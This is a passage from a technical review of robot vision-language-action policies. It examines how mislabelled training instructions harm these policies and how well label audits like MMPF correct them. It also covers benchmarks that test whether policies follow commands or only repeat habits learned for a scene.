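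Suppose a dataset has ten tasks and an episode is labelled "place bottle in box". The head camera's evidence is 70% for "pick up bottle" and 30% for the attached label, the robot's readings are 60% to 40% for picking up, and the wrist camera is blocked. With weights of 0.73, 0.71 and 0 respectively, the combined odds are about 2.5 to 1 for "pick up bottle", so the audit flags the label.

The audit depends on most labels being correct, because it compares each label with the others. In the earlier example of five kitchens with the names of the mug and the bottle swapped, an episode's nearest neighbours might all come from the same kitchen and contain the same error, which would make the wrong label look correct.

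### How the researchers created the errors

In simulation, Holk and colleagues corrupted LIBERO's labels in two ways. For "instance-dependent" noise, which imitates an annotator who confuses similar behaviours, they chose episodes that resembled another task's and gave them that task's label. For "clustered" noise, which imitates a systematic error, they divided each task's episodes into five groups of similar recordings, chose one group and changed a fixed fraction of its labels to another task's.

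The reported noise rate is 30% in both cases. But if the five groups were equal in size, changing every label in one group would corrupt only 20% of the task's episodes. Either the chosen groups were larger than average or the clustered noise was below 30%.

On the real-robot data they used uniform noise, which spreads the wrong labels evenly over episodes and tasks.

In LIBERO, the audit proposed the right replacement for every wrong label it detected. However, the simulated errors suit the audit, since Holk and colleagues used the Cosmos-Embed vectors both to place the errors and to look for them. They acknowledge that this and LIBERO's clearly separated tasks probably helped the audit choose corrections.

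The uniform errors are a fairer test in this respect, and the audit still did well. Its proposed corrections were right 94.9% of the time on one real-robot dataset and 97.9% on the other, which involves a bottle and a mug. It also found 99.2% of the wrong labels in the bottle-and-mug dataset. At those two rates, the wrong labels it missed or miscorrected would make up less than 1% of that dataset, down from 30%.

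### What filtering did for the policies

Holk and colleagues trained SmolVLA policies from scratch on the corrupted LIBERO data, with and without the flagged episodes. They repeated each training run three times with different random seeds. The table gives average success with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | No filtering | Flagged episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% (50.6–66.7) | 77.5% (71.8–83.2) |
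| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% (58.3–82.4) | 76.7% (62.7–90.6) |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% (41.6–60.4) | 51.2% (39.9–62.4) |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% (75.6–96.7) | 83.2% (78.6–87.8) |
| Counterfactual version of Object | 15.0% (6.0–24.0) | 30.9% (25.8–36.0) |

Of the four standard suites, only Goal shows a clear improvement, and it is also the only one in which the policy cannot identify the task from the starting scene. Holk and colleagues count Spatial as an improvement too, but its intervals overlap heavily.

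The Goal result is close to what the mixture formula predicts. With ten equally common tasks and 30% of labels wrong, a policy that samples from the mixture attempts the requested task 70% of the time. If the filtered policy's 77.5% is the rate at which the robot completes a task once it attempts the right one, the unfiltered policy should succeed about $0.70 \times 77.5\% \approx 54\%$ of the time. The measured 58.7% is slightly higher, but its interval includes 54%. Testing one noise rate isn't enough to confirm the formula, and the filtered policy also had fewer recordings to learn from.

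Less accurate audits helped less on Goal. The researchers adapted the CLIP-based scoring that Xiao and colleagues had used to choose new labels, and filtering with it gave 66.0%. Confident learning, which flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability, gave 62.8%.

Filtering can also reduce success, which fell from 51.0% to 17.0% on LIBERO-10 with LEMoN, a method that compares neighbours in both the recordings and the label text. The threshold used for LEMoN's reported accuracy flags about as many episodes as there are errors. At that threshold, between a quarter and slightly over a third of the flagged LIBERO-10 episodes had correct labels. Removing them would still leave mostly correct data, so the number of mistakes alone doesn't explain the drop. The removals may have fallen heavily on a few tasks, but the paper does not break them down by task.

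### Why the standard Object score hides the damage

In the LIBERO-Object scene built around alphabet soup, every recording shows the robot fetching the soup. Changing some of the labels to "pick up the milk" does not change the recorded actions, so fetching the soup remains the best prediction for any instruction. The policy therefore succeeds on the standard test, where the instruction in that scene is to fetch the soup.

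*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that a high Object score can depend very little on the wording of the instructions. When researchers replaced every test instruction with a generic command such as "do something", the VLA π0 still completed 43.4% of Object tasks, compared with 2.2% of Goal tasks. With an added steering method, it completed 96.2% of Object tasks and 5.4% of Goal tasks.

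In the counterfactual test, the robot is told to grasp the milk in a scene where the usual task is to grasp the soup. Holk and colleagues built their own version because the original benchmark was not yet public. They recorded whether the robot grasped the object named in the instruction (a faithful grasp) or the object from the scene's usual task (a biased grasp).

| Result on the counterfactual test | No filtering | Flagged episodes removed |
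|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 28.3% | 41.4% |
| Grasped the scene's usual object | 40.3% | 14.3% |
| Completed the request | 15.0% | 30.9% |

Wrong labels can directly train the policy to ignore instructions, which is the habit this test detects. In the clean data, the soup scene never appears with the instruction "pick up the milk", so the policy has no example of what to do. The corrupted data may pair that instruction with a recording of the robot taking the soup. Filtering removes such recordings.

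But filtering adds no example of the robot taking the milk in that scene, which may be why biased grasps fell by 26 points while faithful grasps rose by only 13. If no episode counts as both biased and faithful, the share in which the robot grasped neither object rose from 31% to 44%. The filtered policy still often fails to pick up the object the user asked for.

Completed requests rose by more than faithful grasps did. The unfiltered policy completed about one request for every two faithful grasps, and the filtered policy completed about three for every four. Some of the gain therefore came after the robot had picked up the right object, and the paper does not explain why.

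The improvement also doesn't depend on using MMPF for the audit. After filtering with confident learning instead, the policy completed 30.8% of the counterfactual requests, almost the same as with MMPF, though it grasped the usual object somewhat more often, at 19.6%.

### Removing or correcting the flagged episodes

Holk and colleagues used real robots to compare removing flagged episodes with relabeling them as the audit proposed. Their Table dataset has 1,260 demonstrations in which a robot focuses on, navigates to, picks up or places a mug or a piece of paper. They trained π0.5 on each version of the data and tested each policy in 20 trials per stage, for a total of 80.

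| Training data | All stages (95% interval) | Focus | Navigate | Pick up | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 73.8% (63.2–82.1) | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Removal, confident learning | 67.5% (56.6–76.8) | 85% | 80% | 45% | 60% |
| Removal, MMPF | 78.8% (68.6–86.3) | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| Correction, confident learning | 85.0% (75.6–91.2) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Correction, MMPF | 90.0% (81.5–94.8) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% |

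Compared with no cleaning, removal with MMPF led to only four more successes in 80 trials, which could easily be chance, while correction with MMPF led to 13 more. The intervals for correction and no cleaning barely overlap, and a direct comparison of the two success rates suggests the difference is unlikely to be chance if the trials are independent. However, each row appears to come from a single trained policy, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

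Correcting a mislabelled recording has an advantage over removing it because the recording still shows a competent movement. If an audit removed exactly the mislabelled 30%, the policy would lose about 380 of the 1,260 demonstrations. Correcting their instructions keeps the movement data and gives the right instructions more examples.

Holk and colleagues say the loss of data is most visible in placing, where success with MMPF was 40% after removal and 65% after correction. But with confident learning, success was 60% after removal and 40% after correction. With 20 trials per figure, the placing results are too noisy to support the explanation. The results for picking up support it better, because success was higher after correction with both MMPF (100%, against 45% after removal) and confident learning (95%, against 75%).

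The second dataset, Bottle-mug, has 2,980 demonstrations of picking up and placing a bottle or a mug. The researchers tested only correction on this dataset, with 40 trials per policy. The success rate was 62.5% without cleaning (interval 47.0–75.8), 60.0% with confident learning (44.6–73.7) and 77.5% with MMPF (62.5–87.7). MMPF had only six more successes than no cleaning, and the intervals overlap, so the result is suggestive at best.

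Confident learning probably didn't help here because it proposed the right label for only 67.2% of the errors it detected. Even if it had detected every error, about 10% of the dataset's labels would have remained wrong. MMPF's corrections also had little effect on placing the mug at the missing corner of a rectangle, where success was 20% without cleaning and 30% with it. That task seems to need better arm control more than better labels.

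Neither real-robot experiment included a counterfactual test. The success rates therefore don't separate choosing the right task from carrying it out.

### One noise rate and a fixed list of tasks

All of these policies were trained on data with a nominal noise rate of 30%, so the experiments can't show whether mislabeling 5% of the data would do noticeable harm. They also can't test the earlier prediction that a low error rate is enough to redirect a policy when the requested task is rare in its scene. Holk and colleagues do not say which of the two kinds of simulated noise they used for the policy results.

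The main comparison also lacks a policy trained on the original, uncorrupted data. Without one, it is unclear whether the 77.5% on LIBERO-Goal means that filtering undid nearly all the damage or only part of it.

The audit needs a fixed list of tasks with several episodes of each, but most of the hindsight instructions described earlier are freely written sentences, many of them unique. The audit would treat "pick up the mug" and "grab the cup" as different tasks, even if annotators used both for the same behaviour. It also can't propose a correct label if the robot did something that isn't on the list. Holk and colleagues suggest pooling evidence across similar sentences, but leave this and a test on naturally occurring errors to future work.

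### Studies that vary the amount of noise

Some related experiments test several noise rates, though their labels are not instructions. *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (2019) describes policies that imitate movements in a requested style, with programs assigning the style labels. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise before the programs labeled each recording. The policies' adherence to the requested style fell roughly in proportion to the share of changed labels, though slightly more slowly.

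The mixture formula predicts nearly this result for a policy that samples between two equally common behaviours. But the errors were probably mild, because a little noise mostly changes the labels of recordings near the boundary between two styles.

*PAVE* flipped a critic's labels and found a less regular decline in success. Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered success on LIBERO-Plus by 3.2 points, and flipping the next 10% lowered it by only another 1.1. On a second benchmark, the drops were 2.8 and 1.3 points. The policy also had other training signals to rely on.

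*Cross-Domain Transfer via Semantic Skill Imitation* (2022) varies the kind of error as well as the amount. In a simulated kitchen, the researchers changed how long each labelled skill lasted, made the labels less certain, or replaced them with labels for the wrong skill. Their method tolerated some completely wrong labels, but frequent and confident errors impaired learning. This fits the earlier contrast between vague and false labels.

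### Swapping labels on the same recordings

*Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) compares labels with more natural errors. The researchers built NILS, a system that detects the objects in a video, tracks how they move and change, and has a language model write an instruction from the results. They trained the policy Octo on the same BridgeData V2 recordings with three sets of labels, one each from crowd workers, NILS and Google's Gemini.

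In simulation, the policy trained on crowd labels interpreted the command correctly in 41.7% of attempts, by the researchers' measure of grounding, compared with 29.6% for NILS labels and 11% for Gemini labels. Success rates, the usual measure, were below 5% for all three and would have hidden most of the difference. Human raters separately judged 16% of Gemini's labels correct, compared with 84% of NILS's, when both systems were given the start and end of each task.

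As in Holk and colleagues' counterfactual test, bad labels mainly affected what the robot tried to do. But the labels also differed in wording and detail, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap. On a real robot, the policy trained on crowd labels interpreted the command correctly in 83% of 30 attempts and the policy trained on NILS labels in 90%, a difference of about two attempts. The NILS researchers call the crowd labels the ground truth, although they found a YouTube link among the instructions in BridgeData V2.

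Nair and colleagues also had problems with crowd labels. Removing "do nothing" and unclear episodes raised success from 10% to 50% at moving the stapler and from 30% to 80% at reaching the cabinet, but only from 70% to 90% at opening the left drawer. Each figure comes from ten trials.

Filtering a dataset changes its size as well as its accuracy. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021) controls for size in a study of agents that follow written directions through buildings. A scoring model ranked 170,000 machine-written instructions by how well they matched their routes. Agents trained on the best-ranked instruction-route pairs consistently did better than agents trained on the same number of random pairs. Holk and colleagues did not include an equivalent test with random removals.

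Larger cleaning projects usually look for other faults. *ABot-M0* (2026) combined six public robot datasets and discarded about 16% of the trajectories, for reasons that included empty or garbled instructions, black images and jerky movements. These checks would not catch a fluent but false label such as "open the oven". The paper warns that poor text alignment effectively turns a VLA into a policy that ignores language, but the ablations it lists concern the network's design and do not test this. *RoboDrop* (2026) tests data cleaning by corrupting the actions or timing in 10% of LIBERO episodes, leaving the instructions unchanged.

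## What trained policies do with wrong, vague or reworded commands

We can tell whether a policy has understood a loosely worded command or is only following habit when the user wants something other than the scene's usual task. The policy should still do what the user wants if it infers intent, but will do the usual task if it relies on habit.

The earlier example of the coffee drinker fails this test because the mug was both what the speaker wanted and what people usually fetched. Adding a third object fixes this. Suppose a counter holds a teacup, a large mug and a bottle, and the robot fetched the bottle in every training recording from that counter.

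| Command | Follows the words | Infers the aim | Follows habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | No task | No task | Bottle |
| "Grab me that bottle thing" | Bottle | Bottle | Bottle |
| "Get the cup, I want a big coffee" | Teacup | Mug | Bottle |

The three accounts each predict a different result only for the coffee request. All three predict the same result for the loosely worded bottle request, so success at such requests is not evidence of understanding.

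Most of the studies in this section tested trained policies without varying the training labels, so they can show which explanation fits a policy's behaviour but not whether relabeling or annotation noise caused it.

### Nonsense commands and random nouns

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The robot made almost the same movements as before and reached for the salad dressing. The strings contained no goal for it to infer, so it was repeating behavior it had learned to associate with the scene. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood.

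Zhou and colleagues present the nonsense test as an illustrated example, without a success rate. Their paper is inconsistent about milder changes. In the introduction, they report severe sensitivity to small paraphrases, but in the results they describe apparent stability when the instructions change and attribute it to overfitting.

*Encoded but Not in Control* reports a similar test. The researchers either replaced the object words in each instruction with random nouns or replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions. The table shows how often each policy completed the original task.

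| Suite and instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Object, random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Object, random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| Goal, original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Goal, random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| Goal, random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

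Each Object scene has one usual task, so habit explains most of the Object results. It also explains why these policies completed at most 11.5% of requests for a different object in the same scene. But habit alone does not explain why a random sentence hurts performance more than random nouns. Unfamiliar wording seems to disrupt the robot's movements even when the scene reveals the task, as it did when Wanna and colleagues reworded instructions for OpenVLA.

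The Goal results need another explanation, because all ten tasks start from the same scene. When random nouns replaced the correct object names, π0.5 still completed the original task four times out of five. The rest of the sentence may have been enough to identify the task. Five of the ten commands have a pattern that no other command shares, such as "turn on the …" or "push the … to the front of the …". Three others share "put the … on the …", and the remaining two share "put the … on top of the …". A policy that recognised only these patterns, but carried out its chosen task perfectly, would succeed about 70% of the time by completing the five distinctive tasks and guessing within the other two groups.

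Two policies scored somewhat above 70%, perhaps because the researchers replaced only "eligible" object expressions, or because of chance in which nouns were drawn. Either way, the policies appear to treat parts of the sentence as a label for a trained task. These results give no reason to think that the policies inferred what the speaker meant, as a person might by guessing that "turn on the giraffe" referred to the stove.

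The researchers also used a simple classifier to identify the requested object from the two VLAs' internal representations of the instruction. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, even though the arm usually went to another object. This rules out the explanation that the name was lost during processing, but it is weak evidence of comprehension because the classifier read the part of the network that receives the object's name as input. By the paper's measure, the instruction contributed 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action generation on LIBERO and about 10% on a real robot.

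### Fifteen ways to ask for an apple in a pan

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) told a real robot running π0.5 to put an apple in a pan, varying the wording but keeping the objects in the same places. The policy succeeded with "Put the red apple in the pan" but with only 5 of the 14 other wordings.

| Worked | Failed |
|---|---|
| "Grab the apple and set it on the pan" | "Onto the pan, place the apple" |
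| "Lift the apple and rest it on the pan" | "Take the apple and place it onto the pan" |
| "apple on pan" | "Move the apple onto the pan" |
| A passive sentence | A sentence with typing mistakes |
| A rambling description of the scene and task | A request with detailed grasping directions |

The other four commands that failed were a medium-length sentence, one that called the apple "the fruit", and the vague requests "Put the apple away" and "Move the apple". When told to put the apple away, the arm moved at random without heading for the apple.

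The policy seems to respond to some strings of words and not to others with the same meaning. If it had understood the request, it should not have succeeded with "grab" and "set" but failed with "take" and "place". A habit tied to the scene doesn't explain the difference well either, since the scene was the same each time. Chen and colleagues' own system, in which a large language model writes a program for the robot, succeeded with 12 of the 14 wordings, so they were not hopelessly obscure.

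The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only one task and the paper does not state the number of attempts per wording. Every success rate it reports for π0.5 in this test is either 0% or 100%, as would be the case with a single attempt per wording. If so, some of the differences between near-synonyms could be due to chance.

### Commands in Greek

Researchers can also study weak instructions by giving a policy commands in a language it has only partly learned. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) used a language model to translate LIBERO's instructions into Greek, then trained policies on the original demonstrations with half the instructions in English and half in Greek.

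On LIBERO-10, their first policy completed 84.6% of tasks when commanded in Greek. It still completed 82.6% of them when given the Greek command for a different task. The same training recipe reached only 13.6% with Greek commands on LIBERO-Goal, about the rate expected from guessing among the ten tasks. The policy therefore scored well on LIBERO-10 by repeating learned behavior regardless of the command. Without the wrong commands as a control, that score would have looked like evidence that the policy understood Greek.

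A better recipe raised success on Goal to 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2% in three training runs, compared with 4.4% or less under wrong commands, so these policies do use the Greek words. For the first run, Kirouane and colleagues checked which of the ten goals the robot had achieved by the end of each episode, over 100 episodes per language. The robot had completed a different task in 82% of the failures under Greek commands and in none of the failures under English commands.

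The English figure is based on very few episodes, because that policy succeeded with about 96% of English commands. The Greek figure is more informative. In 29 of the 42 Greek episodes that ended with the wrong task, the robot put the bowl on top of the cabinet. In eight of those 29, the command was to put the wine bottle there, so the robot got the destination right and the object wrong. This fits a policy that uses some of the words in the command but also tends towards one task in that scene. LIBERO has the same number of demonstrations for each task, so that tendency probably doesn't come from one task being more common in the data.

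The size of the suite matters too. On 90 tasks in 20 scenes, policies trained in both languages completed 27.4% of tasks when given Greek commands and 62.5% when given English ones. They still completed 20.5% when given wrong Greek commands, which is three-quarters of their success rate with correct ones. A policy that recognised the scene and picked one of its tasks at random would complete about 22%.

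### When the translator changes

Kirouane and colleagues then had a different language model translate the ten Goal commands, without retraining the policies. Success fell by 30.8, 24.8 and 14.4 points in the three runs. Some of the changes were small, such as replacing a word for "stove" that also means "kitchen" with the everyday word for a hob ring. A user would mean the same thing by either word, so a policy that inferred the aim should have handled both. One new translation wrongly turned the wine rack into a wine store, but the researchers left it in to avoid changing the test after seeing the scores.

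The same policies handled new English wording much better. Success fell by an average of 3.9 points when commands were reworded, for example from "turn on the stove" to "switch the stove on". It fell by 4.7 points when everyday synonyms such as "hob" and "cupboard" replaced the name of an object or surface in seven of the ten commands. The policies had trained on only one English wording per task and could not infer the task from the starting scene, so this tolerance probably comes from the pretrained language model, which the researchers left unchanged during training.

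This is good evidence that a policy can follow words it never saw in robot training. But the first set of rewordings kept all the nouns and the second replaced only some, so the policy still had other clues about which of the ten trained tasks was meant. The random-noun test shows that such clues can help a lot.

This study did vary the wording of the training labels. With seven Greek phrasings per task instead of one, the average drop from changing translator shrank from 23.3 points to 12.3. The largest drop among the three runs with seven phrasings was 13.4 points, smaller than the smallest drop with one phrasing. Varied labels therefore seem to make a policy less dependent on one writer's habits, which supports collecting several descriptions of each recording. The experiment did not vary the labels' accuracy, so it does not show what happens when some descriptions are false.

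None of this could be seen in the training loss. Near the end of training, six policies had losses between 0.780 and 0.791, but their success rates with Greek commands ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%. The policy that followed Greek commands best had the highest loss. This is consistent with the limit, described earlier, on how much the instruction can lower the loss.

### When every scene offers several tasks

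*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark in which repeating learned habits helps a policy little. Every training demonstration and test has its own layout and set of extra objects. Each scene contains several familiar objects and places to put them, so the image alone rarely identifies the task.

To check the design, they gave π0.5 a random instruction from the benchmark in place of the correct one. Success fell substantially, though they show the size of the drop only in a chart. They report that the policy succeeded only when it attempted the right task by chance. On LIBERO-Object, the same model kept about two-thirds of its success with random sentences.

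Wilcox and colleagues also measure whether a policy that completes some task completes the right one. If $S$ is the rate at which it completes the requested task and $D$ the rate at which it completes a different one, the language following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

π0.5 follows the words of its commands, and its errors come mainly from vision and movement. On familiar tasks, it succeeded 62.8% of the time and had a language following rate of 87.6%, which implies that it completed a wrong task in about 9% of trials. In most of its failures, it completed no task at all. It also confused similar-looking objects, mistaking peaches and tomatoes for apples.

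The policy did much worse with kinds of object absent from the training demonstrations. Its success rate fell to 26.4% and its language following rate to 44.1%, so the robot completed the wrong task more often than the right one. In the two-armed version of the benchmark, a general-purpose model, GPT-6.1-Sol, controlled the robot through tool calls without training on the benchmark. It succeeded 52.4% of the time with unfamiliar kinds of object, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, but was far too slow to run in real time.

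The researchers did not train a matching policy on repetitive scenes, so it is unclear how much the varied scenes contributed to π0.5's good language following. Variety alone was clearly not sufficient, because a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations and labels, but without a pretrained vision-language model, had a language following rate of only 18.9% on familiar tasks.

### Commands that the robot should not carry out

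Sometimes the right response to a command is to stay still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained policies in LIBERO-Goal with empty, neutral, nonsensical, impossible and wrong-task instructions, always from the same starting state. For two versions of GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started moving. The robot started moving even when the command was impossible, seemingly by default.

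The researchers tried three ways to stop the unwanted movement. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies. A separate check held the robot still if the first planned movements were nearly the same as those for an empty instruction. It stopped five of the six policies when there was no real task. But it could also block valid commands on a suite like LIBERO-Object, where a policy may move the same way with or without an instruction.

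The third method changed the training data to fine-tune the policy to hold still when it received no task. The policy then never completed a task when given none, but it did not reliably stay motionless, and it still started moving when given impossible commands.

Hindsight relabeling offers no obvious help here, because an accurate hindsight dataset contains no impossible commands. A dataset of instructions given in advance could contain them if operators sometimes received such commands and declined to act, and the team kept those recordings. None of these studies compared the two kinds of dataset on this point.

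A robot that fails an impossible task may not have recognised the problem. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compares a normal run with one in which something the command assumes is no longer true. In pairs where only the normal run succeeded, the first 20 actions were still similar, averaging above 0.65 on the paper's similarity measure for every model. The robots often started much as usual and failed later, which looks more like habit than a decision to decline.

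*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) sorts the commands that a robot should decline into those that refer to a missing object, ask for something physically impossible or beyond the robot's abilities, contradict themselves, or rest on a false premise, such as a request to close a drawer that is already closed. Doing nothing about a closed drawer also serves the user's aim, but declining because an object is missing may not. If someone asks for a cup and the only vessel on the counter is a mug, a helpful person might bring the mug. A benchmark that expects the robot to decline would count that as an error, so a good score on such tests is evidence that the robot reads commands carefully, but not necessarily that it understands what the user wants.

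### When the literal words are not the aim

The coffee request in the opening table needs a policy that can go beyond the literal command. *RoboIRGBench* (2026) comes close to testing this. It takes instructions that name the target and rewrites them so that the robot has to work out the target from the conversation, the scene or some reasoning. Policies that performed well with the original wording did not reliably do so with the rewritten instructions. Adding a stronger external vision-language model helped in several cases, but many failures remained, both in identifying the target and in carrying out the movement.

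The benchmark rewords each command but keeps the original task, so a policy trained in the same scene could succeed by repeating what it learned to do there. The failures are easier to interpret, since they show that the policies could not reliably work out the goal from an indirect command. The researchers compared finished policies, so the results don't show whether more indirect language in the training labels would have helped.

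*InstructVLA* (2025) did train on such language, adding 650,000 annotations. It tested the policy on 80 new simulated tasks, some of which require understanding a situation or breaking a request into steps. The policy outperformed a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA by 96%, and a system in which GPT-4o interpreted the request for a separate action model by 29%. These results suggest that a policy can learn to handle less literal requests. But the researchers also changed the network so that it kept more of its pretrained knowledge and could reason before moving, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the annotations from that of the design.

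*HINT* (2026) uses a separate component to interpret the command. Each time the action changes, a reasoning model selects the object the robot should act on, and a visual tracker then keeps marking that object for the policy. In three long tasks, this substantially improved target selection over policies that received only the command. Because the policy only has to go to the marker, the gain shows that a good interpreter helps, but not how much a policy could learn about intent from its training labels.
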